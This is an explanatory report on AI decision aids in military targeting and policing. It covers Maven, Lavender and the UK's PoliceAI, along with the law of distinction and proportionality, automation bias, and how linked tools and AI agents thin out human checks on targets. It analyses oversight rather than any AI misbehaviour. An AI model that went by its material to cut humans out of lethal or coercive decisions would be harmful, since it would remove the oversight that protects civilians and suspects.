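# AI decision aids in policing and the armed forces: uses, oversight and rules for human-machine teams

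## What a decision aid is and where the human decides

A decision aid is software that gives a person an analysis, a prediction, a ranking or a recommendation and formally leaves the decision to that person. Soldiers and engineers mostly call it a decision-support system. Armed forces have had such tools for decades, and police forces have them too. The newer element is machine learning, in which software works out rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An intelligence analyst may now open a list of possible targets that software has already ranked, and a patrol officer may get an alert about a passing car before looking at it. A person still formally approves what happens next, but the value of that approval depends on when it comes in the process and what the person could see by then.

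*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts familiar tools such as navigation apps and online shopping recommendations as decision aids. A navigation app compares routes and proposes one, and the driver decides whether to take it.

### Office software, decision aids and weapons

A decision aid, unlike a word processor, adds information that nobody typed in, such as a risk score, a link between two records or a guess about who is in a photograph. The line between decision aids and other software is blurry. A search tool that lists every intelligence report containing a certain name, in date order, is close to a filing cabinet. Once it ranks those reports by importance or condenses forty of them into a paragraph, it affects what the analyst sees. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law,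 drew roughly the same line at a 2023 panel in The Hague. According to *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), which summarises her remarks, the military systems of most interest analyse what is happening on the battlefield as well as showing it.

*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts decision aids into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive tools, and notes that many systems do more than one of these jobs. In an example from the ICRC, a descriptive tool labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A predictive and prescriptive tool labels it as an enemy tank and a threat, with 85 per cent confidence, and recommends long-range artillery as the best response. The second output combines an identification, a threat assessment and a plan, so the operator cannot tell from the single percentage how sure to be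 of each.

Once switched on, an autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2025) examine what happens when such a weapon or a decision aid mistakes a civilian for a combatant. The weapon attacks the civilian unless something prevents it, whereas the decision aid's error causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. To reduce the risk from the weapon, designers and commanders limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and they may keep a way to switch it off. With the decision aid, preventing harm depends almost entirely on whether the user can challenge, correct or ignore its output.

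The same hardware can fall on either side of this line. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system has to be classified by how a force uses it. They also warn that a decision aid can in effect become an autonomous weapon if an operator under time pressure approves whatever it suggests. Only evidence from actual use can show how often that happens.

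### Four functions that software can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a job into four functions, and designers can automate each of them a little or a lot, independently of the others. Engineers used to rank automation on a single scale, from fully manual to fully automatic. A single scale suggests that every gain in automation is a loss of human control, and it doesn't show which part of the job the machine has taken over.

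| Function | Military example | Police example |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software that keeps a radar or camera on a moving vehicle | A number-plate reader that records passing cars |
| Analysing it | Object recognition in drone video, as in the US military's Maven programme | Facial recognition that compares a face with stored photographs |
| Choosing an option | A tool that proposes which weapon to use against which target | Patrol-planning software that recommends where to send cars |
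| Acting | A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode | A speed-camera system that issues a fine with no officer checking the picture |

The first three rows describe decision aids. In the fourth, the software carries out the decision itself. The speed camera is probably the closest thing in ordinary policing to an autonomous weapon, and people tolerate it because the penalty is small and the driver can appeal.

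The row a tool sits in matters a good deal. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer at the defence company Thales who spoke on the panel that Woodcock summarises, observed that when software only detects objects in satellite images, its output passes through several people who can catch a mistake. When software selects the action, far fewer people can catch a mistake before it takes effect. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who once watched hours of drone video and now checks the boxes that software has drawn on it has a new task, which can go wrong in different ways.

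### The targeting cycle

Targeting is the work of finding, identifying, approving, attacking and assessing a target. National doctrines divide it differently. Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases, which in practice overlap and loop back on one another.

Commanders start by setting the goals that the attacks should serve. Computerised war games may shape what a commander expects, but Blanchard and Bruun think software that directly supports decisions at this level is still more an aspiration than a reality.

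Staff then identify possible targets, put them on lists and choose a means of attack. Decision aids are reportedly already used for these tasks. Software can compare a person's daily movements with those of people already under suspicion and nominate that person as a target if the patterns match. Other tools calculate the damage a given bomb would do to a given building. To estimate collateral damage, according to the ICRC study, the user enters the weapon, the delivery method, the type of target and the civilians or civilian buildings nearby, and the software returns a score. In many modern armed forces, a score above a set threshold sends the decision to a more senior commander, so the estimate helps determine who decides as well as informing the decision. The study adds that planners may adjust a strike plan until the estimate falls. They may do so in good faith, to spare civilians, but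 this can distract them from the question of whether to strike at all.

In the third phase a crew or unit locates the target, confirms it and attacks. Software can track the target, send an alert when it reaches a certain place and indicate which weapons are available. Time is short, and much of the software's purpose is to speed up the process. The ICRC study reports some estimates that searching for and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours. Finally, analysts assess the damage, and software can help with this too.

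The officer who approves a strike acts near the end of the targeting process. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. If that is roughly right, most of the choices that shape an attack come before the formal approval, and software used only for intelligence work still affects most of the decision. The problem grows when a force links its tools, so that one flags a threat, another drafts a plan and a third picks the weapon. The ICRC fears that the person at the end would then be left to judge only whether to trust the system.

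### From a report to a charge

Police work has no agreed diagram of this kind, but a typical case moves from a report to intelligence, suspicion, a stop or arrest, and then a charge.

A member of the public calls, or an officer sees something. Call-handling software may suggest how urgent the matter is. Officers or analysts compare the report with what the force already holds, and software can link records, check a number plate against a list of wanted vehicles or offer possible names for a face. They may then suspect a particular person. An alert on a patrol officer's screen can merge analysis and suspicion into one step, since it arrives with the analysis done and a name attached. The officer then decides whether to stop, search or arrest, often within seconds. The charge, or formal accusation, comes last. Depending on the country, a police officer or a prosecutor makes it after reading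 the evidence, which software may have sorted or summarised.

In both policing and the armed forces, the software tends to come early in the process and the formal human decision late. Nobody can take back a missile once it is fired, but a supervisor can release a suspect, a prosecutor can drop a case and a court can throw out the evidence. These later checks help people who are charged more than people whom the software flagged by mistake and the police let go, because a stop that turns up nothing seldom reaches a judge.

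### In the loop, on the loop, in a team

A human is *in the loop* when the system does not act until a person approves, as when a bank's app holds a payment until the customer presses "confirm". A human is *on the loop* when the system acts unless a person stops it, as when cruise control brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. A Patriot missile crew is in the loop in manual mode and on the loop when it supervises automatic fire.

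Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that neither position guarantees much by itself. A customer, for example, can press "confirm" without reading the amount. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it omits, without adequate checking. A driver accepts the output when he follows a navigation app past a "road closed" sign. A writer misses an omission when she overlooks a wrong word because the spellchecker did not underline it. Omissions are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts the user to check.

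Many governments and campaigners ask for *meaningful human control*, which means that a person should understand, influence and answer for a decision as well as approve it. People disagree about exactly what this requires. According to Woodcock, Klonowska objects that the phrase implies a human who judges the situation independently of the machine, when in practice nobody can separate the human's influence from the machine's. She also thinks it treats control as either present or absent. A user with five hours to weigh a recommendation is in a very different position from a user with one hour, even if both count as being in control.

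*Human-machine teaming* means arranging work so that people and software each do part of one task, with their roles, information and authority set in advance. For example, some cars have parking assistants that steer while the driver brakes and watches for children.

People disagree about whether "team" is the right word. Jurriaan van Diggelen, who studies military teaming at the Dutch research organisation TNO, defended the idea on the same panel by comparing an AI system to a new employee. The manager assigns a task, sees how it goes, and grants more or less autonomy next time. Unlike an employee, however, software cannot be disciplined or put on trial. The ICRC insists that such systems remain tools and that responsibility for a legal judgement cannot pass to a machine.

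The comparison also has a practical weakness. Van Diggelen's manager relies on trust that grows with each success. With a decision aid, that trust is part of the problem because, according to the ICRC study, a long run of correct outputs makes operators more likely to dismiss the chance that the next one is wrong, even when they know the system's error rate.

"Tool" also has a drawback, because it suggests that the software does not influence its user. Nadibaidze and colleagues are uneasy even about "support" and "aid", which imply that the software helps. "Team" seems defensible as a description of how a task is divided, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the software shares the blame. "Decision aid" likewise describes what the software is for, whether or not it helps.

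### The legal tests

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies three main rules to an attack. *Distinction* requires the attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and not at civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. *Precautions* require the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, including checking that the target is what it appears to be.

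Software can supply evidence for these judgements. In a panel discussion summarised by Woodcock, Neil Davison, a scientific adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), said that an algorithm only ever yields a technical proxy. It may detect the shape of a tank, but whether a soldier may lawfully attack that tank at that moment depends on its surroundings and on what the people nearby are doing. The law also requires commanders to assess information from all available sources, and a well-designed aid could help with that. The ICRC does not conclude that commanders should stop using the software, but it considers relying on one system's output alone unlikely to be enough. Blanchard and Bruun leave open how far a commander may rely on probabilistic advice when the law requires a judgement about particular circumstances.

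Police powers rest on different legal tests, which vary by country. In the United States, since the Supreme Court decided *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer may briefly stop someone on *reasonable suspicion*, which requires specific facts that the officer can put into words. An arrest requires *probable cause*, which is a stronger ground. In England and Wales, an officer who arrests without a warrant generally needs reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and to believe that the arrest is *necessary*. European human-rights law also requires *proportionality*, which means that the intrusion on a person's rights must not outweigh the legitimate purpose it serves. For police use of force, American courts instead ask whether it was *objectively reasonable*.

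"Proportionality" means different things in war and in policing. A commander may lawfully launch an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians, provided that the number is not excessive for the military gain. Police officers have no such allowance under European human-rights law, which permits force that may kill only when it is absolutely necessary for a purpose such as defending someone from violence.

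In both war and policing, the law requires a judgment about a particular person or object at the time, while much of the software looks for resemblance to a pattern. Davison gave the example of men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area. That description is not a lawful basis for an attack, and an algorithm that learned to target such men would have an unlawful practice built into it. The English code on stop and search similarly rules out suspicion based on generalisations about which groups commit crime. An alert can still give an officer good grounds, depending on the information it is based on. For example, a number plate that its owner reported stolen that morning identifies one car, while a high score for everyone who lives on a certain street does not single out any of them.

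## What armed forces use and plan to use

The best-known military decision aid is the Maven Smart System, a software platform that the American company Palantir develops for the Pentagon. It began as a tool for spotting objects in drone video, which is only the analysis function in the four-function model of Parasuraman and colleagues. It now also gathers the data, proposes which weapon to use and passes on the order once a person has approved an attack.

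### How Maven works

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the Maven Smart System in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* describes what he showed, and other accounts provide most of the details it leaves out.

Maven's data feeds include drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, supply data, intelligence reports and maps, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*. Stanley said that decision-makers used to look at eight or nine separate systems every day to see all this.

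Computer-vision software searches the pictures for objects that resemble the examples it learned from. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to do this, because analysts were watching video for up to 16 hours a day and, in Stanley's words, "they get tired, they get distracted, they miss things". The software was supposed to show them where to look. Stanley said in September that commanders once waited hours for new satellite images and now receive them within minutes, with possible targets already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

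Next, Maven puts the results on one shared map. If a drone and a satellite each report a truck, the software or an analyst has to work out whether there are two trucks or one. Users can still view the feeds separately by switching types of data on and off, if they think to do so.

To nominate an object on the map as a possible target for attack, the user selects it. "Left click, right click, left click," Stanley said. "Magically, it becomes a detection." The detection then goes into a workflow, a sequence of stages that staff work through.

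Maven then proposes ways to attack the target. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of an officer who directs artillery for a corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers. A decision aid can show this officer the likely threats, their order of priority and the units best placed to engage them. The officer compares the options and picks one.

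After a person approves, Maven sends the target information and the order to fire to the artillery units. It connects directly to the system the Army and Marine Corps use to control their guns and rockets, so nobody has to retype the coordinates. This prevents typing errors, but one fewer person reads the coordinates before the guns fire.

Stanley presented having all of this in one system as an advantage, but it also resembles the chain of linked tools that worried the ICRC. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official who distinguished a platform that shares information from one that commands forces. The official thought it would be "a big deal" if staff began to run attacks from Maven instead of using it to find targets and hand them to people for review. A former official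 also complained to DefenseScoop that viewers of the demonstration had concluded that AI was running the war in the Middle East, which the official said was untrue.

### What language models added

Object recognition works on pictures, but much intelligence is text. A large language model, which learns to produce text from huge amounts of writing, lets an analyst ask a question in plain English and get a summary of many reports. It can also draft a report or an order. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would offer Claude, a language model made by the AI company Anthropic, to American defence and intelligence agencies through its software. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon later disrupted this arrangement.

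Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, according to officials cited in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Reading that much at two minutes a page would take 25,000 people working eight-hour days. "Process" may mean anything from indexing a page to summarising it, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the text affects decisions about targets. But people cannot be reading most of it, so analysts largely see what the software has selected, and a report it passes over may never reach anyone.

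Language models also matter for writing documents. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list situation updates, mission reports and changes to standing orders among those a decision aid can write. The Marines have already replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application, although Terrill does not specify whether it uses a language model.

### From experiment to permanent programme

The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the Maven Smart System in August 2020. The test did not go especially well, but by 2022 the software was central to the corps's targeting. In May 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office signed a five-year contract for the system with Palantir, worth up to $480 million. The first order, for $153 million, began the move from prototype to production, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart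 System*. The order was to give thousands of users at five combatant commands access to the software (Albon 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). A combatant command is the headquarters for all American forces in a region or for a function such as transport. A year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion.

The number of Maven users has grown faster than the contract. The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, put it at 20,000 in 2025. It was about 50,000 by January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official whom Harper (2026) quotes in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. The Army is building Maven into its training and education, as Stenson (2026) reported in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*.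 On 1 October 2026 a new licence opened Maven to the whole Marine Corps, including the reserves. The user figures cover every kind of work, so they don't show how many people use Maven to choose targets and how many use it to track supplies.

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a *programme of record* by the end of September. Such a programme has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, which makes it hard to cancel. Feinberg also moved Maven's administration from the geospatial agency to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. New purchases were to go through an Army agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years. According to Observer's *Alex Karp, Palmer Luckey and the Pentagon’s New Defense-Tech Order* (2026), the Army says it has not committed to spending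 that sum.

The order was a little odd because the geospatial agency already had a programme of record called Maven, dating from 2023. When DefenseScoop asked how the two differed, the Pentagon declined to answer, citing operational security. Emelia Probasco, who co-wrote *Beyond Targeting*, told the same outlet that the new status mainly signals to the armed services that they should organise training and maintenance. She worried that the change might also slow Maven down, since she attributes its growth partly to how little structure it had.

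It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline for changing Maven's management. In August it had a Maven programme director, but an official said that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). An official CDAO page, *Colonel Melissa Solsbury*, places the director in the Pentagon's research and engineering branch, which fits the planned change. Two senior officials discussed Maven at a conference eight days before the deadline, but Harper does not report either of them saying the change was complete. Vincent's article on the Marine Corps licence, published three weeks after the deadline, does not settle the question either.

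The Pentagon asked for more than $1.5 billion for the 2027 fiscal year to expand access to Maven, but the money had probably not arrived by November. The government was then still running on a stopgap budget due to expire on 11 December, and one analyst expected the defence spending bill to slip to early 2027, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. A stopgap budget normally continues the previous year's programmes and does not pay for new ones. So the transfer of management seems to have gone ahead, at least in part, while the permanent funding still awaits approval by Congress.

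### The tempo of the Iran war

Maven's largest known use so far is Operation Epic Fury, the American air campaign against Iran that began in early 2026. All the figures for the campaign's pace come from American officials or from reports of what they said.

| Period | Targets reported | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| First 96 hours | Over 2,000 | Over 500 |
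| 38 days of the campaign | 13,000 | About 340 |

Officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb the 2,000 targets struck in the first four days, and Stanley said it helped the military strike the 13,000 targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander for the region, wrote that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He added that people would always make the final decision to shoot.

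The first day is probably the weakest evidence of what the software can do, though it looks the most impressive. Staffs prepare for a possible war long in advance, and many of the opening targets may have been on lists for months or years. The later average is better evidence because planners had presumably used up many of the obvious targets by then, although it covers strikes on old targets as well as new ones.

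The first day's figures average one target every 86 seconds, but many teams work at once and a team may have studied a target weeks earlier, so the average is not the time anyone spent on a single decision. To estimate that time, an outsider would need to know how many people reviewed the targets and when. The figures also don't include how many of the targets were correct, and the campaign's early strikes included one on a school in Minab.

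### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Supporters of Maven often repeat that 20 people using it did targeting work that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published the comparison in 2024, after analysing the use of Maven in the XVIII Airborne Corps, where the 20 worked in 2022. The claim therefore has research behind it, but that research relied on unusually good access to one enthusiastic unit.

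The task was to run a targeting cycle, mostly for artillery and missiles. The war in 2003 relied heavily on aircraft, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call planning air attacks significantly more complex, because aircraft need crews, escorts and refuelling. If many of the 2,000 were planning air attacks, their job was harder, and that accounts for part of the saving.

Other technology also improved in the nineteen years between the two dates. Networks became faster, satellite images more plentiful and digital maps common, so a staff without machine learning would presumably have needed fewer than 2,000 people by 2022. The 20 people also depended on others whom the comparison does not count, such as the engineers who adapted the software and the people who labelled images to train it.

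The most important omission from this comparison of staff numbers is how often people chose a wrong target. It also doesn't show whether some of the other 1,980 people used to catch mistakes while they copied and compared information. The comparison seems to be good evidence that software can remove a lot of clerical work from targeting, but much weaker evidence that 20 people can exercise the judgement of 2,000.

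### What the Pentagon plans next

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 that set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for managing battles and supporting decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through several steps of a task by itself and can operate other software. In Stanley's demonstration of Maven, the user moves a target from each stage to the next. An agent could complete several stages and present a finished plan. The commander might still have to approve the plan, but would have fewer points at which to stop and ask why the target was included.

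GenAI.mil, another of the seven, is more like office software, which staff can use for general work such as writing and research. The Pentagon opened the portal in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and has since added tools from OpenAI and xAI. It is also exploring trials of AI for drafting contracts and giving legal advice, with people still involved, according to Defense One. These tasks are far removed from weapons, but the portal gets hundreds of thousands of people used to asking a language model first.

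The Iran campaign pushed Maven towards logistics. Stanley said the war had revealed the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. In July, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco had made a similar point about artillery, that guns run out of shells sooner if software lets them fire sooner and more often.

Their first proposal is therefore to use a decision aid for ammunition supply. At present a planner forecasts what the guns will need, collects reports of what they have left, writes an order and arranges the transport. The stock reports are reputedly incomplete and inaccurate, and much of the coordination happens by email, chat and voice. Maven already holds the list of coming targets, so it could estimate the shells required. If it also had data on stocks and road conditions, it could keep a draft order up to date for a commander to review and send. In September the Army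 awarded Palantir $48.1 million for related software to replace nine old ammunition-management systems, according to Observer.

The second, more ambitious proposal concerns the planning of air attacks. American forces plan most of these on a 72-hour cycle that dates from the Vietnam War. Staff choose the targets, match each target to a weapon and each weapon to an aircraft, and then find a crew, an escort and a tanker to refuel the aircraft. If any of these is unavailable, they try another combination. They have done much of this work in Excel and PowerPoint, where copies at different headquarters can stop matching, and an out-of-date copy can lead to civilian deaths or an attack on friendly troops.

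Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think that software could keep one current list of targets, assign aircraft the way delivery companies route parcels, and write the long, rigidly formatted orders. They do not think it can replace mission planners' judgement. After an attack, language models could help staff read mission reports and assess the damage, which affects the next list of targets.

The paper acknowledges that these systems are proposals and do not exist. It identifies access to data as the main obstacle, since small units keep much of the information in their own spreadsheets and slides. It also predicts savings on the scale of the XVIII Airborne Corps, so the doubts about that comparison apply here too. There is a good case for replacing inconsistent spreadsheets. Shortening the 72-hour cycle is riskier, because people can use some of that time to notice that a target has changed.

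### NATO and Britain

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Project Maven*. In August 2026, NATO (2026) announced that the system had reached full technical operational capability on 22 June. The announcement concerns whether the system works and is in place, and does not show how commanders use it to choose targets. NATO also faces a difficulty the Pentagon does not, because its members own most of the forces and each has its own legal rules and secrets. Software can share a list of targets across the alliance, but a member may still refuse to attack one of them.

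Britain plans to build a "digital targeting web", as its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 calls it. The government promised more than £1 billion for it and set delivery for 2027. The web would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the services, so that a sensor on a ship or in space could find a threat and an F-35 jet, a drone or a cyber operation could deal with it. Its purpose resembles Maven's, with the emphasis on connecting systems. As with the American plans, faster connections do not settle who checks the target or how long they have to do it.

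### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's systems have received more criticism than any others, largely because of two investigations by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) describes Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and *'Lavender'* (2024) describes a system that marks people as potential targets. Both articles rely on anonymous current or former members of Israeli intelligence.

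Some of what is known about Gospel comes from the military itself. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 in a day. The military has also said on its website that Gospel gives recommendations to an analyst, who then makes a separate identification. The two sides largely agree on Gospel's speed but disagree about how much people checked its recommendations.

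Lavender is more contentious. According to Abraham's sources, it used surveillance data to score almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Signs such as changing phones often could raise a person's score. The sources said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and officers who checked a sample found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, up to about 3,700 people were marked by mistake.

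The sources also said that officers might spend about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. This check could catch a woman whom the software had mistaken for a male militant, but it would be unlikely to catch a male civilian flagged for a suspicious pattern of phone calls, which is the most important mistake to catch in a system built on such patterns.

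The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement to the *Guardian* in April 2024, it denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

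The main question in the dispute over Lavender is whether analysts really made the independent examination that the military's rules require. Whether Lavender is a "system" or a "database" matters less, since a database that combines sources and points to likely militants is still a decision aid. The military's statement describes its rules, which is not evidence that people followed them, and Abraham's sources describe what they say happened under pressure, so both accounts could be partly true. Outsiders cannot check the testimony against records, but it is hard to dismiss because it comes from several people who say they used the system.

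### What is known about China

The best public evidence on China is what its army tries to buy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), another CSET study, examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. The winners included private firms and universities as well as the large state-owned arms companies. In October 2025 Reuters reported on tenders and research papers that involved the Chinese language model DeepSeek. In one paper, researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

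That claim resembles the one about 20 people and 2,000, but there is less evidence for it, because no outside group is known to have tested it. A contract shows that officers wanted a tool and found a supplier, not that the tool works or that a commander relies on it. The most sensitive purchases are presumably never made public. The records suggest that China wants decision aids for many of the same tasks as the United States, but they cannot show how much progress it has made or what a Chinese officer must check before approving a recommendation.

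## What police forces use and plan to use

Few police forces have a system as broad as Maven. Most buy separate tools from separate companies. These tools are easiest to sort by the decision each one informs.

| Decision | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Where to patrol | The time, place and type of past crimes | Streets or map squares to visit |
| Whom to treat as high risk | Arrests, convictions, complaints or answers to a questionnaire | A score or risk level for a person |
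| Who is in an image | A face from a camera and a set of stored photographs | Possible matches with similarity scores |
| Which call comes first | The caller's words, the location and earlier calls | A suggested priority, or a different agency to handle the call |
| What the evidence shows | CCTV, phone data and documents | Transcripts, translations, summaries and clips to watch |
| What the report says | Sound from a body camera and a few facts that the officer enters | A draft account of the incident |

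### From patrol maps to draft reports

Patrol software typically divides a town into small squares and marks those where recent crimes suggest that another is likely. A sergeant who disagrees can easily send the car elsewhere. A risk score has longer-lasting effects because it is attached to a named person, and officers may see it each time they look that person up. According to Police Foundation research cited in *Police.AI*, a commentary from the London security think tank RUSI, British forces also use prediction to forecast demand, manage the risk of domestic abuse and find links in intelligence.

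Live facial recognition uses cameras, often on a van, to scan the face of everyone who walks past, and software to compare each face with a watchlist. If the resemblance passes a set threshold, an officer gets an alert and decides whether to stop the person, whom the officer can then question on the spot. Retrospective facial recognition starts from an older picture, such as a still from a shop camera, and searches stored photographs, mostly of people the police have arrested. A match gives a detective only a name and a resemblance, so the detective needs other evidence to connect that person to the crime.

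A serious investigation can collect hundreds of hours of CCTV and the contents of several phones, and evidence tools pick out what a detective should watch or read. The detective, like an analyst using Maven, then sees mainly what the software has selected. Marina Ahmad, a member of the London Assembly, raised a longer-term problem in a report that LBC's *Junior police officers told to 'do their own legwork'* covered in November 2026. Officers gain expertise partly by going through evidence themselves, so new recruits who leave that to software may never learn to spot its mistakes.

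Report-writing software can affect a case from beginning to end, although it looks the most like ordinary office software. A police report is often the only official record of an incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, writes that American courts and lawyers use these reports when they consider probable cause, pretrial detention and plea bargains. A judge may therefore rely on text the software generated without ever having heard of the software.

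### PoliceAI and the plan for England and Wales

England and Wales have 43 local police forces, and each chief constable decides what software to use. The government wants more consistency. The Home Office's white paper *From Local to National* (January 2026) proposed a national centre for AI and a National Police Service that would buy technology centrally. The centre, PoliceAI, opened on 10 June 2026 inside the College of Policing, which sets professional standards.

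PoliceAI's laboratory tests commercial and freely available models on British police work and adjusts them where necessary. A second team helps forces pay for, install and learn to use the tools. A third coordinates policy and will publish a register of the AI that forces use. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), PoliceAI will build models from scratch only in exceptional cases and will not run the software that officers use every day. Chief constables, rather than PoliceAI, will continue to decide whether using a tool is ethical.

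Most of its first-year tasks are clerical, such as assembling case files, analysing CCTV, checking how officers have classified crimes, and disclosure. In disclosure, the police and prosecutors review what they have collected and give the defence anything that might help it. This work is tedious and a reasonable candidate for automation, but a missed message can matter more than a badly written summary. If software leaves out the one text that supports a defendant's alibi, the officer who reads the summary has no obvious reason to look for it.

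Up to ten forces will test tools for sorting, summarising and disclosing digital evidence during 2026–27, and the government plans to extend them to every force in 2027. In *Policing Minister on the launch of PoliceAI*, the Home Office promises technical assessments of the software's performance. But the government announced the national rollout before the pilots had begun, which will make the rollout awkward to stop if the results are poor.

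The plan for emergency calls is more cautious. The government does not currently support police using AI to answer 999 calls, but software will transcribe them, along with 101 non-emergency calls. It will also sort the 101 calls so that, for example, a complaint about a broken street light goes to the council. Some control rooms are piloting software that analyses calls and alerts operators to risks in real time. A few forces have chatbots that sort non-urgent questions online.

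Facial recognition is the most visible part of the plan. The Home Office paid for ten vans in 2025 and will add 40, so Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026) describes an increase from 10 to 50. At the June launch, the government said that 40 more units would triple capacity, which implies that about 20 already existed. Both can be true, because London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had their own equipment before the Home Office bought its ten vans. The government also plans to give forces a new algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027.

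The Metropolitan Police arrested 962 people using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. The government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of such arrests or the resulting convictions, so it cannot easily estimate what another 40 vans would add.

### £75 million, £115 million or £140 million

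PoliceAI gets £75 million over three years from a £115 million package for AI and automation. The package also covers the 40 facial recognition units, call handling and software that copies information between police databases. The government is spending a further £26 million on a national facial recognition system, bringing the total to £141 million, which ministers round to £140 million.

Some of the confusion comes from the police. The NPCC's *AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026), a press release from the council of police chiefs, announced a "£115m centre". RUSI's figure of £125 million matches none of the Home Office's figures. The £16.5 million for modernising contact with the public is probably also part of the £115 million, because the factsheet lists call triage among the things the package funds.

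PoliceAI's £75 million, divided equally, would give each force about £580,000 a year. That is not much for a large organisation, but forces have little spare money of their own to invest in technology. The National Audit Office's *Police productivity* (2025) estimates that pay takes up 77 per cent of police funding.

### Where the six million hours come from

The government says that AI will free six million hours of police time a year, equivalent to 3,000 full-time officers. Ministers expect to reach that level by 2028, according to Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* (2026). England and Wales have roughly 147,000 officers, so the saving would be about 2 per cent of their time, which is plausible for software that transcribes interviews and blurs faces in videos.

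The method behind the estimate is weak, however. According to a footnote in the white paper, officials took existing AI projects, mainly for redacting and sorting files, and estimated the average number of hours saved per pound spent. They then multiplied this average by the new budget, so doubling the budget doubles the estimated hours saved, whatever the police spend the money on. The calculation also assumes that a tool for analysing CCTV or classifying crimes will save as much time per pound as a redaction tool. Officials describe the result in the footnote as a rough approximation of magnitude, but ministers left this warning out of their announcements.

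The white paper does not give the average. If the £115 million is spread evenly over three years, that is about £38 million a year, or £6.40 for each hour saved. That would be very good value, but the figure excludes whatever the forces spend on licences, training and checking.

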